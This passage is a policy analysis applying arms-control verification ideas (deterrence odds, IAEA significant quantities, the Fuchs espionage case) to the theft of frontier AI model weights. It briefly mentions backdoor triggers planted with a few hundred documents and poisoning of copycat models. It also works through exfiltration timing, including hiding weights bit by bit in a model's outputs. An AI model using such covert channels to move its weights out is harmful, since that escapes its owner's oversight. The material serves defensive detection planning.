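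Von Stengel's version of the game is closer to theft because the violator can cheat several times and keeps the earlier gains even if the inspector catches a later attempt. Its example is a series of thefts that together yield enough nuclear material for a bomb. Under the game's assumptions, the inspector's best schedule is the same however many thefts have already succeeded, which would suit a company that does not know what it has lost. But in these games an inspector stops a violation by catching it, whereas a company may discover a theft only after the file has gone.

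### The odds that deter

Suppose a government gains G from a violation that nobody detects and loses L if the other side catches it. Let p be the probability of detection. The violation succeeds with probability 1 − p, so its average value is

(1 − p)G − pL.

Cheating does not pay if this is zero or less, which means that

p ≥ G/(G + L).

To deter a violation, detection must be at least 50 percent likely if the loss from being caught equals the gain from cheating undetected. If the loss is four times the gain, 20 percent is enough. This reasoning suits a hidden missile, which the violator may have to destroy after it is discovered.

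A thief who has copied a model's weights keeps them after discovery. The thief therefore gains G either way and pays the penalty L only if the victim detects the theft. The average value is G − pL, and theft does not pay only if

p ≥ G/L.

If the penalty equals the gain, detection must be certain to deter theft. If the penalty is four times the gain, detection must be at least 25 percent likely. If the penalty is smaller than the gain, even certain detection would not deter the thief.

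Many thefts would fall between these cases, because a quick response could deny the thief part of the gain. If the thief keeps a share k of the gain after discovery, the condition becomes p ≥ G/(L + (1 − k)G). The table gives the minimum detection probability for three sizes of penalty.

| Penalty | Thief loses the whole gain | Thief keeps half | Thief keeps everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the gain | 67% | 100% | Impossible |
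| Equal to the gain | 50% | 67% | 100% |
| Four times the gain | 20% | 22% | 25% |

Whether the thief keeps the file matters a great deal only when the penalty is light, so a government that cannot threaten a heavy one has to concentrate on finding thefts early and limiting the use of what the thief took.

### Ten attempts, or one that works

A government that keeps stealing will probably get caught eventually. If each attempt has a 20 percent chance of being detected and the attempts are independent, the chance that ten in a row go undetected is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent, so the victim has about an 89 percent chance of detecting at least one.

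This helps the victim if the thief needs all ten attempts, perhaps to collect a training method in pieces. It helps much less if one attempt can yield a complete set of weights, because the first attempt will go unnoticed four times in five and the thief can then stop.

Repeated theft can also make the penalty less effective. With a 20 percent chance of detection, a single theft is not worthwhile if the penalty is at least five times the gain. But if a government steals ten times, keeps everything and faces only one round of sanctions however many thefts are discovered, the penalty would have to be about 11 times the gain from one theft. If the victim punished each discovered theft separately, five times would still be enough.

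The figure of 89 percent also depends on the attempts being independent. A thief who has found a route that the company does not monitor can use it ten times at little extra risk. But an investigator who discovers one theft may find traces of the other nine.

### Fred Iklé's objection

The formulas assume that punishment always follows detection. Iklé, whose warning about weak responses Ranger repeated in the INF debate, had already attacked that assumption at RAND in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960). He developed the argument in a Foreign Affairs article of January 1961, "After Detection—What?", and later ran the American arms control agency.

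Forty years later, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) reviewed the article's argument. Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. Economic and political sanctions might worry a cautious government but would have less effect on an adventurous one. The injured country might also choose not to punish a past violation because doing so would spoil its other plans.

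Iklé distinguished between restoring the military balance and punishing the violator. If the victim merely resumed the weapons programme it had given up under the treaty, the violator would be no worse off than without a treaty. Iklé summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". L is then zero in the formula for arms treaties, so only certain detection would remove the advantage of cheating. A thief who keeps stolen AI model weights would still gain even if caught.

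On August 30, 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear tests, and within 60 days it had carried out 30 in the atmosphere. This was not strictly a violation, because the pause in testing was no longer formally in force. Kennedy ordered American tests to resume at once, but the first ones were small and mainly a political reaction, according to the National Academies. Although the United States was free to test again, it was not ready for a full atmospheric series until the spring of 1962, so the Soviet Union gained several months.

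Iklé thought that to deter cheating, a victim had to do more than restore its military position. It had to be visibly willing to make what Iklé called a "double sacrifice" by spending more on defence and risking a faster arms race. If an AI model were stolen, the equivalent might be trade restrictions that hurt American exporters as well as Chinese buyers.

If the victim might not respond to a theft it detects, the chance of punishment is the chance of detection multiplied by the chance that the victim will act. Suppose a thief keeps everything it stole even when caught, but faces a penalty of four times the gain. A 25 percent chance of detection is enough to deter the thief if the victim always responds, but detection must be 50 percent likely if the victim responds half the time, and certain if it responds one time in four.

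### What penalties have cost

Past penalties have usually been light or uncertain. Ranger cites a 1987 assessment by the Republican senator James McClure, who could name only one recent case of an American president taking compensatory measures over arms control violations. In that case, Reagan stopped observing the SALT limits, put cruise missiles on bombers and kept some older submarines in service. McClure complained that Democrats in Congress were already trying to reverse these measures.

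Sanctions have a mixed record. Roberts reports that the American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited them with helping to move North Korea during the nuclear crisis of the 1990s, but North Korea still tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Iraq faced much harsher terms after 1991, including intrusive weapons inspections, but it had just lost a war. Governments have also learned to aim sanctions at particular companies. These sanctions can ruin the companies but may do little harm to the state behind them, especially if another company can take over the work.

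Indictments harm a state even less. A government hacker charged in the United States may have to avoid countries that would extradite them, but can keep working at home. Prosecutors do, however, put evidence on record, which may help persuade allies to join sanctions.

Export controls on chips can impose a much larger loss on a country that wants to build advanced AI. But L should include only the loss that depends on the theft, so controls already in force add nothing to it, although they lower G by limiting what the country can do with stolen weights. Washington could turn some controls into a penalty by offering to relax them while the pledge held and restoring them after a theft.

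Nobody can put exact values on G and L, but we can compare them roughly. Stealing a frontier model could save the thief the cost of training it and about eight months of work, based on the usual estimate of China's lag. Charges against a few officers and sanctions on one or two companies would probably hurt a large state less than the theft would help it. If so, L is smaller than G, and better detection alone would not deter the theft. Broad trade or chip restrictions might do enough harm to outweigh the gain, but they would also hurt the country imposing them, so the thief might doubt that it would impose them.

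### What the calculation leaves out

Deterrence depends on what the thief believes. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (Lippitz and Strait, 1989), a study from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, bases its model on the potential violator's own estimates of the odds and the stakes. A government that wrongly thinks an intrusion is undetectable may try it against a company that would catch it nine times in ten. Uncertainty can also help the defender. Fisk's panel noted that Soviet officials planning a secret test would not know exactly what American intelligence could detect.

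The simple formulas also give honest behaviour a value of zero. Lippitz and Strait assign a value to a treaty that both sides keep, and a cheater risks losing that value. China would have something to lose from breaking a no-theft pledge if the pledge protected China's own secrets or came with other benefits. If the pledge mainly protected American companies, China would lose little if it collapsed. Lippitz and Strait also allow for false accusations, which weaken deterrence because a government that expects to be punished even if it complies has less reason to comply.

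The formulas also assume that a single decision maker weighs the gain against the loss. Lippitz and Strait mention insubordination as one possible cause of a violation, which could easily happen with espionage. An intelligence agency may win praise and a larger budget for stealing a model, while the sanctions hurt exporters and diplomats. An officer who acts without orders may not consider the sanctions at all. In such cases, a threat against the state would deter the theft only if its leaders knew what their agencies were doing and could stop them.

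## Nuclear safeguards and the size of a significant violation

Nitze defined effective verification in terms of "militarily significant" violations, but his definition did not specify how large a violation had to be to count as significant. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had to choose numbers because its inspectors needed to know how many containers to open and how often to return.

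The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not turn civilian nuclear material into bombs. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, these countries declare their nuclear material and let inspectors verify the accounts. The inspectors aim to detect in good time any removal of a significant quantity of material from peaceful use, which is known as "diversion".

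### Eight kilograms of plutonium

The agency's Safeguards Glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 percent uranium-235. The figure for less enriched uranium is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, since a country would have to enrich it further before it could build a weapon. These figures allow for the metal that a bomb maker would lose in processing, so they are larger than the amount in the finished bomb.

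An agency official explained in 1992 that the quantities relate to a country's first nuclear explosive. Eight kilograms of plutonium would matter a great deal to a country with no bombs but hardly at all to one with thousands. The value of a stolen AI model likewise depends on what the thief already has.

### A month, three months or a year

The IAEA bases its deadlines on conversion time, which is how long a country would need to turn the diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. It assumes that the country has already built the necessary plants, practised with substitute materials and made all the non-nuclear parts. The 2001 edition of the agency's glossary gives the conversion times and the detection goals.

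| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| Oxides and other unirradiated compounds of these | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Uranium below 20 percent enrichment | 3 to 12 months | One year |

The agency says detection time should roughly match conversion time, but its detection deadline for the most dangerous material is longer. A country that took plutonium metal the day after an inspection could finish the bomb parts about three weeks before the one-month deadline. It would still have to assemble the bomb, which conversion time does not include. The agency sets longer deadlines in countries where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material.

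The advisory group that recommended these numbers offered them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as strict requirements, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

### How many cans to open

The 2001 glossary gives two standard detection probabilities, 90 percent ("high") and 20 percent ("low"). The 2022 edition adds a medium level of 50 percent. Inspectors turn the chosen level into a number of containers with the formula

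n = N(1 − β^(1/D)),

where N is the number of containers in the store, β is the chance of missing a diversion that the agency will accept, and D is the number of containers a thief would have to empty to get a significant quantity.

Suppose a store holds 100 cans, each containing a kilogram of plutonium, and a thief has to empty eight. Inspectors must measure 26 cans to have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of the emptied cans, but only three to have a 20 percent chance. By the earlier deterrence calculation, a 20 percent chance is enough to deter the thief only if the penalty is at least four times the gain. The agency does not attempt this calculation and calls deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable".

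Factories are harder to check than storage sites because powder and liquid stick to the equipment, so the measured amount never exactly matches the records. Inspectors must decide how large a shortfall to attribute to measurement error. The agency usually sets the threshold so that error alone triggers an alarm no more than 5 percent of the time, and its 2022 edition gives 1 percent as an example. Where measurements are poor, a lower rate of false alarms means missing more real diversions. At this stage, inspectors respond to an alarm by investigating, without accusing anyone.

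All these rates apply to material that a country has declared. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the older safeguards system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, and that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. In the 1990s, the agency gained broader powers to look for undeclared sites.

### Are the quantities too high?

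The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki contained 6.1 kilograms of plutonium and exploded with the force of 20,000 tons of TNT. Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, calculated that the same design with only 3 kilograms would still yield about 1,000 tons, enough to cause severe blast damage across about 40 city blocks. A more advanced design could produce the same yield with one kilogram. The United States had tested bombs with one to two kilograms of plutonium in 1951, and much of the necessary knowledge had since become public.

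Cochran and Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, called the agency's figures "technically indefensible". They wanted an eightfold cut, to one kilogram of plutonium and three of uranium-235. They also argued that the threshold should be well below one bomb's worth, because a country could take a little material from each of several plants.

The sampling formula shows why this would have been expensive. If one kilogram is significant, a thief needs to empty only one of the 100 cans, and inspectors must measure 90 of them to have the same 90 percent chance of detecting the theft. Factories would have had even more trouble. Cochran and Paine describe a fuel plant where about 15 kilograms of plutonium a year collects inside the machinery. Operators can measure this residue to within 10 percent, so the uncertainty grows by 1.5 kilograms a year. It takes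 about five years to approach eight kilograms but less than one year to pass one kilogram, and the plant would then have to shut down for cleaning. Cochran and Paine took this as evidence that the existing system could not give timely warning. An official at a subsidiary of British Nuclear Fuels, which extracted plutonium from used fuel, thought the proposal's real purpose was to close the industry.

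Bruno Pellaud, who ran the agency's safeguards department, answered Cochran and Paine in September 1994. He wrote that the agency had reviewed the quantities repeatedly and had never found enough reason to change them once it considered weapons technology and the cost of inspections as well as the physics. He also made the fair point that inspectors had some chance of detecting a diversion of any size. In the store of 100 cans, inspectors who measure 26 would have a 26 percent chance of noticing that a single can was empty.

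In a Wall Street Journal article that Cochran and Paine reprint, the agency's spokesman, David Kyd, acknowledged that the agency had long known the estimates were too high. "We are in the hands of our member states," he said. "They set the benchmarks." Kyd thought lower thresholds could easily double the $68 million the agency spent on inspections each year.

Other experts disagreed about which adversary the threshold should assume. Carson Mark, who had led nuclear weapons design at Los Alamos, accepted that skilled designers could use less material but doubted that terrorists could, and called a lower standard a "self-deluding mistake". The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*.

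Cochran and Paine had the stronger argument about the physics, and the agency more or less admitted it. But the agency had to decide how to allocate a limited number of inspections, and a threshold can be useful for that even if it is higher than the smallest dangerous amount. The risk is that politicians and journalists will treat 7 kilograms of missing plutonium as harmless. The figures of 8 and 25 kilograms were still in the glossary in 2022.

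Inspectors could not use a threshold for AI theft to decide how many items to check, because copying a model leaves the original in place. Companies could still use it to decide which files to guard most closely and which intrusions to report, and governments could use it to decide which thefts call for a response.

### What China would want to steal

Andrew Lohn leads a team at Georgetown University that studies AI and cybersecurity. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, his testimony to a US congressional commission on April 30, 2026, Lohn (2026) argued that until recently China had limited reasons to steal American AI because the two countries had different goals. American companies want the most capable systems regardless of cost. China wants to spread cheap models, many of them free to download, that are good enough for most purposes. This also takes customers from American companies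 and reduces the influence the United States gets from supplying the world's technology.

China has reasons to distrust American models too. It blocks American AI services, and its leaders may fear relying on technology that the United States could cut off in a crisis or that carries its designers' political views. Lohn cites research showing that someone can plant a hidden trigger in a model with only 250 documents. A leak of Anthropic's code that spring had also revealed a routine for poisoning models that tried to copy the company's product. A Chinese ministry that stole model weights would have to wonder whether they were safe to use.

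Lohn thought the incentives were changing because the leading models had begun to give a tactical advantage, above all in finding security flaws. Outsiders could not try Anthropic's Mythos, so China would have to steal the model to learn what it could do. AI companies had also built up lists of thousands of unfixed flaws, which a hacker could steal and use without running a model.

The same file could be worth a great deal to a Chinese intelligence agency and much less to a Chinese company that already has a good, cheap model. An American estimate of the victim's losses from a theft would not reflect this difference.

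### Five ways to define a significant theft

A pledge could count as a significant violation any theft of the complete weights of a model above a stated capability, such as a certain score on a set of tests. The owner can judge fairly well whether a theft meets this definition, because it knows the file's size, its logs may show how much data left the network, and it can run the tests on its own copy. A government laboratory could repeat the tests. But a thief might copy a compressed version that takes up half the space and works almost as well, or take an unfinished model that scores below the threshold and finish training it. Nuclear inspectors deal with a similar trick by checking separately for containers that are empty, partly empty, or missing only a little material. A pledge could cover any copy from which a thief could recover most of the model's ability.

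A threshold based on a fixed test score would be out of date within months. If China is eight months behind, its own companies will reach today's best American score next summer, and some of them will probably publish the weights. A better threshold would be any model clearly stronger than the best one the thief's country has built itself.

Training compute, the amount of computing used to train a model, is easier to express as a number. The developer has records of how many chips it used and for how long, and outsiders can make rough estimates from the size of its data centres. Lohn notes that SB-53, a California AI law, already defines the companies it covers partly by their computing budget and partly by revenue of at least $500 million.

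Compute is a flawed measure because it reflects the victim's investment, which can be large even when the resulting model is disappointing. A thief could also stay under a compute threshold by stealing a small model that the owner had distilled from a large one. Baker points out that the threshold would need regular updating because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for the same result. If the compute needed fell by two-thirds each year, a threshold set at today's frontier would be nine times too high after two years.

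Months of lead gained is closer to the purpose of the Cold War standard, since it measures the change in the balance between two countries, but nobody can observe it. An analyst has to guess when the thief would have built an equally good model alone, and the accused government can always reply that its engineers had almost done so. Estimates of China's lag in 2025 and 2026 ran from three months to ten. Lohn put it at about half a year, and The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece from before the White House's AI Action Plan, cited seven to ten months. With a threshold of six months, whether the theft of the best American weights counted as significant would depend on whose estimate the two governments accepted. However, this threshold would not need rewriting whenever a better model came out.

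The drafters could instead ask whether the theft gave the thief a dangerous capability it did not have before, such as breaking into well-defended networks or designing a biological weapon. This most resembles the agency's approach, which depends on whether a country could now build its first bomb. Testers would measure the capability on the owner's copy of the model with its safeguards switched off. They might underestimate it, because a thief can train the model further for the one task it cares about. A thief could also evade the threshold by taking the list of security flaws instead of the model.

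A cyber threshold would become outdated as software owners fixed the flaws and as China's own models became able to find them. Lohn warns that fixes often take a long time to reach the systems that need them, so the danger would continue after a patch came out. A biological threshold fits a US-China pledge less well. China already has many trained biologists, so a model with biological knowledge would probably help its government less than it would help a terrorist group.

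Algorithmic secrets are the hardest to measure. The company could train two small models, one with the secret method and one without, and compare how much computing each needs to reach the same score. The result might not hold for large models, and the company could not prove it to Beijing without explaining the method. A description of the method might fit on a page, so the amount of data that left the network would not be a measure of how serious the theft was. A rival could also discover the method independently or hire someone who knows it.

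These secrets keep their value until rivals find them or somebody publishes them, and they have become easier to take. In Lohn's example, a thief with the blueprints for a machine that prints the most advanced chips would still lack the decades of experience engineers need to keep it running. But companies are now writing down more of what their staff know so that AI agents can use it, and a hacker can copy what they write.

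### Three thefts compared

A rough calculation shows how much the choice of threshold matters. Suppose a thief can take the current frontier weights, year-old weights, or a training method. Suppose also that China's best model matches the American frontier of eight months ago, and that without the theft both countries would advance at the same pace.

The current weights would save China eight months, but the year-old weights would save it no time because its own best model is already four months ahead of them.

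Estimating the method's value requires two more assumptions. The first is that the method halves the computing needed to reach any given level of ability. The second is that, without it, more chips and better algorithms would together be equivalent to a tenfold increase in China's computing power each year. China would then need 12 × log 2 / log 10 months, or about 3.6, to make the same progress without the method. If the yearly increase were fourfold, the method would save six months. A minor trick that cut computing by 5 percent would save about eight days at the tenfold rate.

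No source gives reliable values for these rates, so the figures only illustrate the comparison. The table shows how many months thieves starting from different positions would save at the tenfold rate.

| Theft | Thief 3 months behind | Thief 8 months behind | Thief 14 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current frontier weights | 3 | 8 | 14 |
| Year-old weights | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Method that halves computing | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

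A thief who is only three months behind gains more from stealing the method than from stealing the best weights. For a thief who is eight months behind, the method's value catches up with that of the weights over time, because the advantage from the weights shrinks every month as the thief's own models improve, while the method keeps its value until the thief would have found it anyway.

The first row assumes the thief takes a model already on sale. The Cipher Brief considers unreleased models a more valuable target, particularly those that companies use to speed up their own AI research. If the stolen model were three months ahead of anything on the market, each figure in that row would rise by three. If it also made Chinese researchers faster, the gain would be larger than this calculation shows.

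A threshold fixed in months could exclude a theft that erases a small lead. If the threshold were six months and China were three months behind, none of the thefts in the table would count, although stealing the frontier weights would wipe out the entire American lead. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, describe the same problem in disarmament. Hiding ten percent of 4,000 warheads matters much less than hiding ten percent of 100, and when all other weapons are gone, one or two could be decisive. They conclude that verification may have to become more intrusive as arsenals shrink.

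The drafters could solve this by defining a significant violation as any theft worth at least half the current lead. Stealing the frontier weights would then be significant in all three cases, and stealing the method only when the thief was three months behind. The two governments would still have to agree on the size of the lead. Mayhew and colleagues write that each state first decides for itself what counts as a "significant" violation and an "acceptable" chance of detecting it, and that the negotiators then settle on shared definitions. Agreeing on these definitions would be awkward for Washington and Beijing, because each might have to reveal how far ahead or behind it thinks it is.

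The nuclear agency's way of setting deadlines is easier to apply to AI. Stolen weights are like plutonium metal, because a thief with servers ready can use them almost at once. A training method is more like low-enriched uranium, because the thief has to spend months training a new model before getting much from it. A company might therefore have a few months to discover that a method was stolen, but only hours or days to discover stolen weights. The agency's one-month goal for plutonium would let a thief use a stolen model for about four weeks before anyone noticed.

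## Soviet atomic espionage, a theft discovered after it had paid off

In August 1949, American and British investigators worked out from decrypted Soviet cables that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had spied on the project that built the first atomic bombs. Fuchs had started passing secrets in 1942. The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb the same month investigators identified him. No treaty or pledge forbade the spying, but the case shows what a government can still do about stolen knowledge when it discovers the theft years later.

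### What Fuchs passed, and when

Fuchs was a German communist who fled to Britain in 1933 and joined its atomic research in 1941. In late 1943 he went to New York with a British team to work on the American project. The British had vouched for him, and the Americans accepted this without further inquiry, according to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a congressional staff study for the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

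In New York, Fuchs worked on gaseous diffusion, a way of separating the uranium a bomb needs from the more common kind. He gave papers to Harry Gold, a chemist and Soviet courier. Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs* dates one handover to February 25, 1944, and another, of fifty pages, to March 11. That August, Fuchs moved to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. In 1945 he gave Gold what he knew about the plutonium bomb, including a sketch with the important dimensions, and in June he reported that the Americans would test it in July.

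Security officers at Los Alamos listened to telephone calls and read the mail, but as the historian Alex Wellerstein points out in *Why spy?* (2015), they caught no spies there. Fuchs returned to Britain in 1946 to run the theoretical physics division at Harwell, the main British atomic laboratory, and kept passing information until early 1949.

The Soviet test took place on August 29, 1949, and President Harry Truman announced it on September 23. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, quotes a CIA forecast from a year earlier that gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the probable one. Although the United States detected and announced the explosion in less than a month, it took more than five years to discover the theft behind it.

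The evidence against Fuchs came from messages that Soviet agents in New York had sent in 1944, in which he appeared under the cover name REST. Britain's security service, MI5, opened an investigation in September 1949. It needed a confession because it did not want to reveal its source. Fuchs denied everything in December, confessed on January 24, 1950, and signed a statement three days later. His trial took less than ninety minutes, and the judge sentenced him to 14 years.

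### How much time the theft saved

The Joint Committee's study concluded that four spies together had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. It reasoned that the American project would have been that much further ahead if it had known early in the war what the Soviet Union learned from spies by the end of 1945. This measures the research time the secrets would have saved the Americans, but the Soviet project had different delays. The study also counted Bruno Pontecorvo among the four, a physicist who fled to the Soviet Union a year after its first test and may not have passed anything before then.

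Others gave similar estimates of the time saved. Gordon Dean, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, estimated in November 1950 that Fuchs had saved the Soviet Union one to two years, according to a newspaper report headed *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Fuchs told British questioners that his information had saved at least one year and perhaps several. Georgy Flerov, a physicist on the Soviet project, thought the spies had saved "one or two years at most", according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017).

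The argument over how much espionage had helped the Soviet bomb project became heated in Russia in the 1990s, when former intelligence officers claimed that the bomb was built on their information. The scientists replied by publishing the secret record. They agreed that the intelligence had steered them away from wrong approaches but said they had still had many problems to solve themselves, according to History Today's *Catching Fuchs*, which also cites a recent estimate that the spying saved six months to two years. Mark Kramer, who directs Cold War studies at Harvard, thinks the spying helped the scientists much more than they were willing to admit, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019).

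Kramer has a point about false trails, which were expensive. The United States had built three plants to separate uranium, each using a different process, because nobody knew which would work best. Gaseous diffusion, the process Fuchs had worked on, proved to be the best.

But the Soviet Union lacked uranium more than it lacked knowledge. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview*, recorded in 2018, Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says Soviet physicists could have gone ahead without the intelligence, though more slowly. In August 1945 their government did not know where it would get the uranium. By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining or looking for uranium. Soviet scientists had found a hundred tons of uranium oxide in a German town at the end of the war. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head,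 reckoned that the find saved a year in building the first reactor, about as much time as Fuchs saved by many of the estimates.

A stolen bomb design saves time only if the design work would otherwise have finished after the plutonium was ready. Because the uranium shortage held up plutonium production, the lower estimates of the time saved by spying are more believable, although nobody can know how long the Soviet programme would have taken without it.

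Even 18 months was only about a quarter of the American lead. The atomic monopoly lasted a little over four years and would have lasted more than five and a half without the theft. If a theft had to be worth at least half the lead to count as significant, Soviet atomic espionage would not have qualified. Drafters who want their definition to cover such a theft would have to choose a smaller fraction.

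### What Washington could still do

Catching Fuchs led investigators to the rest of the ring. Gold confessed in May 1950, and his information led to the June arrest of David Greenglass, a machinist who had worked at Los Alamos. By August the American codebreaking agency, AFSA (1950), believed that the FBI had identified and arrested all the ring's major figures. But another spy in the project, Oscar Seborer, defected to the Soviet Union with family members in 1951. The FBI eventually learned of Seborer's spying but kept it quiet, and historians exposed it only in 2019. A late investigation may find one thief and still leave the victim wrong about how much was stolen.

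On January 31, 1950, four days after Fuchs signed the confession, Truman ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to continue its work on a hydrogen bomb. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) leaves open whether the spying affected that decision, but finds that it definitely influenced a second directive from Truman. The Soviet test would have been a strong reason to build a bigger bomb even without Fuchs. In Iklé's terms, Truman was trying to restore the American advantage rather than punish the thief. The affair also hurt Britain, because the United States dropped plans to share more of its atomic work.

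Discovering the theft in 1945 would have stopped Fuchs from reporting on later work at Harwell and on the American bomb tests of 1948, though the Soviets would still have had the design. It might also have improved American forecasts of a Soviet bomb. Gordin found that none of the well-known predictions explicitly took Soviet spying into account. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime project, knew the most about the spying but seems to have ignored it. He told the Senate in November 1945 that a secret Soviet effort would probably take 15 to 20 years.

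Groves arranged for the Western allies to buy up 97 percent of the world's known uranium, which Gordin says significantly hampered the Soviet project. This precaution worked even though Groves had not caught the spies, because the Soviets still needed uranium to build the bomb whose design they had stolen.

### In time for what?

Nitze wanted violations detected early enough to deny the violator the benefit. In Fuchs's case, the deadline for detection was some time before the summer of 1949, because the Soviet Union needed four years to build a bomb from his sketch. Stolen model weights are useful much sooner, and the owner has fewer options at each stage as the thief enters the network, copies the file, runs the model, runs it at scale and trains a successor.

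According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights as of December 2025. An American official could likewise have truthfully said in July 1949 that there was no confirmed case of spying at Los Alamos.

An intruder who has entered the network but copied nothing has gained very little. The company can shut down the stolen accounts, change its passwords and keys, disconnect the servers that hold the weights and look for other ways the intruder could get in. Detecting the intruder at this point fully meets Nitze's standard. The company may also have the most time to act at this stage, since intruders often spend weeks in a network before anyone notices them.

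Once copying begins, the time left depends on the size of the file and the speed of the connection. A file of S bytes sent at B bits per second takes

T = 8S/B

seconds. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so it takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, at one gigabit per second. At ten gigabits it takes 13 minutes. A security team that reads its alerts every morning would miss either. If the company limited all outgoing traffic from those servers to ten megabits per second, the same file would take more than nine days, and someone might well notice. Interrupting the transfer halfway is useful, because a model with half its layers missing does not work as it stands, though a skilled thief might repair some of the damage with more training.

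*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) lists two main advantages for the defender. The file is large, and a server running a model does predictable work, mostly multiplying matrices and sending out text. But customers expect to use the model an enormous number of times a day, which gives a thief who controls the server plenty of traffic in which to hide the weights. If the thief could hide one bit of the weights in each word of the model's answers, the whole file would need 8 trillion words, or 80 days of output at 100 billion words a day. This is slow enough for a company to catch if it checks a sample of answers against what the model should have produced. The calculation does not apply to an employee who carries the weights out on a drive.

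The thief can run the model on a single server within hours of copying it. The owner can no longer prevent this, but it can use its own copy to search for the security flaws the thief is likely to find. It can then tell the makers of the affected software, who may fix the flaws before the thief exploits them. The thief's head start is the time the theft went unnoticed. The owner's government can also warn the agencies and companies most likely to be attacked.

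Using the model at scale takes longer because the thief has to find the chips or divert them from other work. A government that learns of the theft during this period can tighten export controls and stop foreign data centres from renting computing power to the thief. It cannot undo what the thief has already done with the first few servers, but the thief may not yet have gained most of the economic benefit.

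The owner has the fewest options once the thief has used the stolen model to help train a successor. The thief no longer needs the original file, so little would change even if the thief really deleted it. The owner can impose penalties, but they would deter another theft only if the expected penalty exceeded the gain the thief keeps. Otherwise, the owner can only do what Truman did and build something better.

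### Why nobody can hand the file back

A government caught with illegal missiles can make amends by destroying them. Each SS-20 that Soviet crews destroyed in front of inspectors left the Soviet Union with one fewer missile, and replacing it would have taken a factory, new parts and months of work.

A government could also let inspectors watch it delete a stolen model. The inspectors could then fill the drive with random numbers and read every number back to confirm that the drive had no room left for the model. This would prove that one drive was clean, but the thief could have another copy in a desk drawer, and inspectors would never know whether they had found every copy.

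This is unfair to a thief who honestly wants to settle the matter. A new government in the thief's country might regret the theft and order every copy destroyed, but have no way to convince anyone that its officials had obeyed. Sanctions would probably continue anyway, so the government would have less reason to give the order.

For the same reason, a victim should not promise to lift sanctions when the thief returns the file. It could instead impose them for a fixed term, or lift them after something outsiders can check, such as the closure of a particular data centre. Neither option would undo the theft. A pledge can forbid copying weights and provide for compensation, but nobody could verify compliance with a clause copied from the INF Treaty's rules on elimination.

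### What late detection is still worth

A victim who fails to detect a theft has not lost everything, because the thief still needs physical resources to use what it stole. The Soviet Union had the bomb's design in 1945 but still had to find uranium, and a country with a stolen AI model still needs chips.

A thief who wanted to run the stolen model on a thousand servers with eight chips each would need 8,000 advanced chips and about ten megawatts of power. China has far more chips than that, so controls would not prevent it. But those chips would then be unavailable for training Chinese models or serving Chinese customers, and that loss grows with every chip the thief cannot buy. Groves's uranium purchases gained time but could not keep the Soviet Union from getting uranium. People thought uranium was rare mainly because few had looked for it, and in 1946 the Soviet Union found large deposits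 in its occupation zone in Germany. Chip controls may likewise work best in the months just after a theft, when the stolen model is most valuable.

Lohn warned that software fixes can be slow to arrive, but even a late discovery of a theft can help defenders decide which systems to fix first. If the theft went undiscovered, they would not know that a foreign agency had a better tool for finding flaws than its own country's models.

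A stolen model also falls behind newer ones. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, the frontier's time horizon after t months will be 2^(t/3.6) times that of a frontier model stolen at the start. A stolen model that can handle 20-hour tasks would then compete a year later with models that can handle tasks of about 200 hours.

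A thief cares more about how the stolen model compares with what its own country can build. The table assumes that the thief's country is eight months behind and that both countries keep improving at METR's rate. Each figure compares two time horizons.

| Months after the theft | Best American model compared with the stolen one | Stolen model compared with the thief's own best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | 4.7 times |
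| 2 | 1.5 times | 3.2 times |
| 4 | 2.2 times | 2.2 times |
| 8 | 4.7 times | 1 times |
| 12 | 10 times | 0.5 times |

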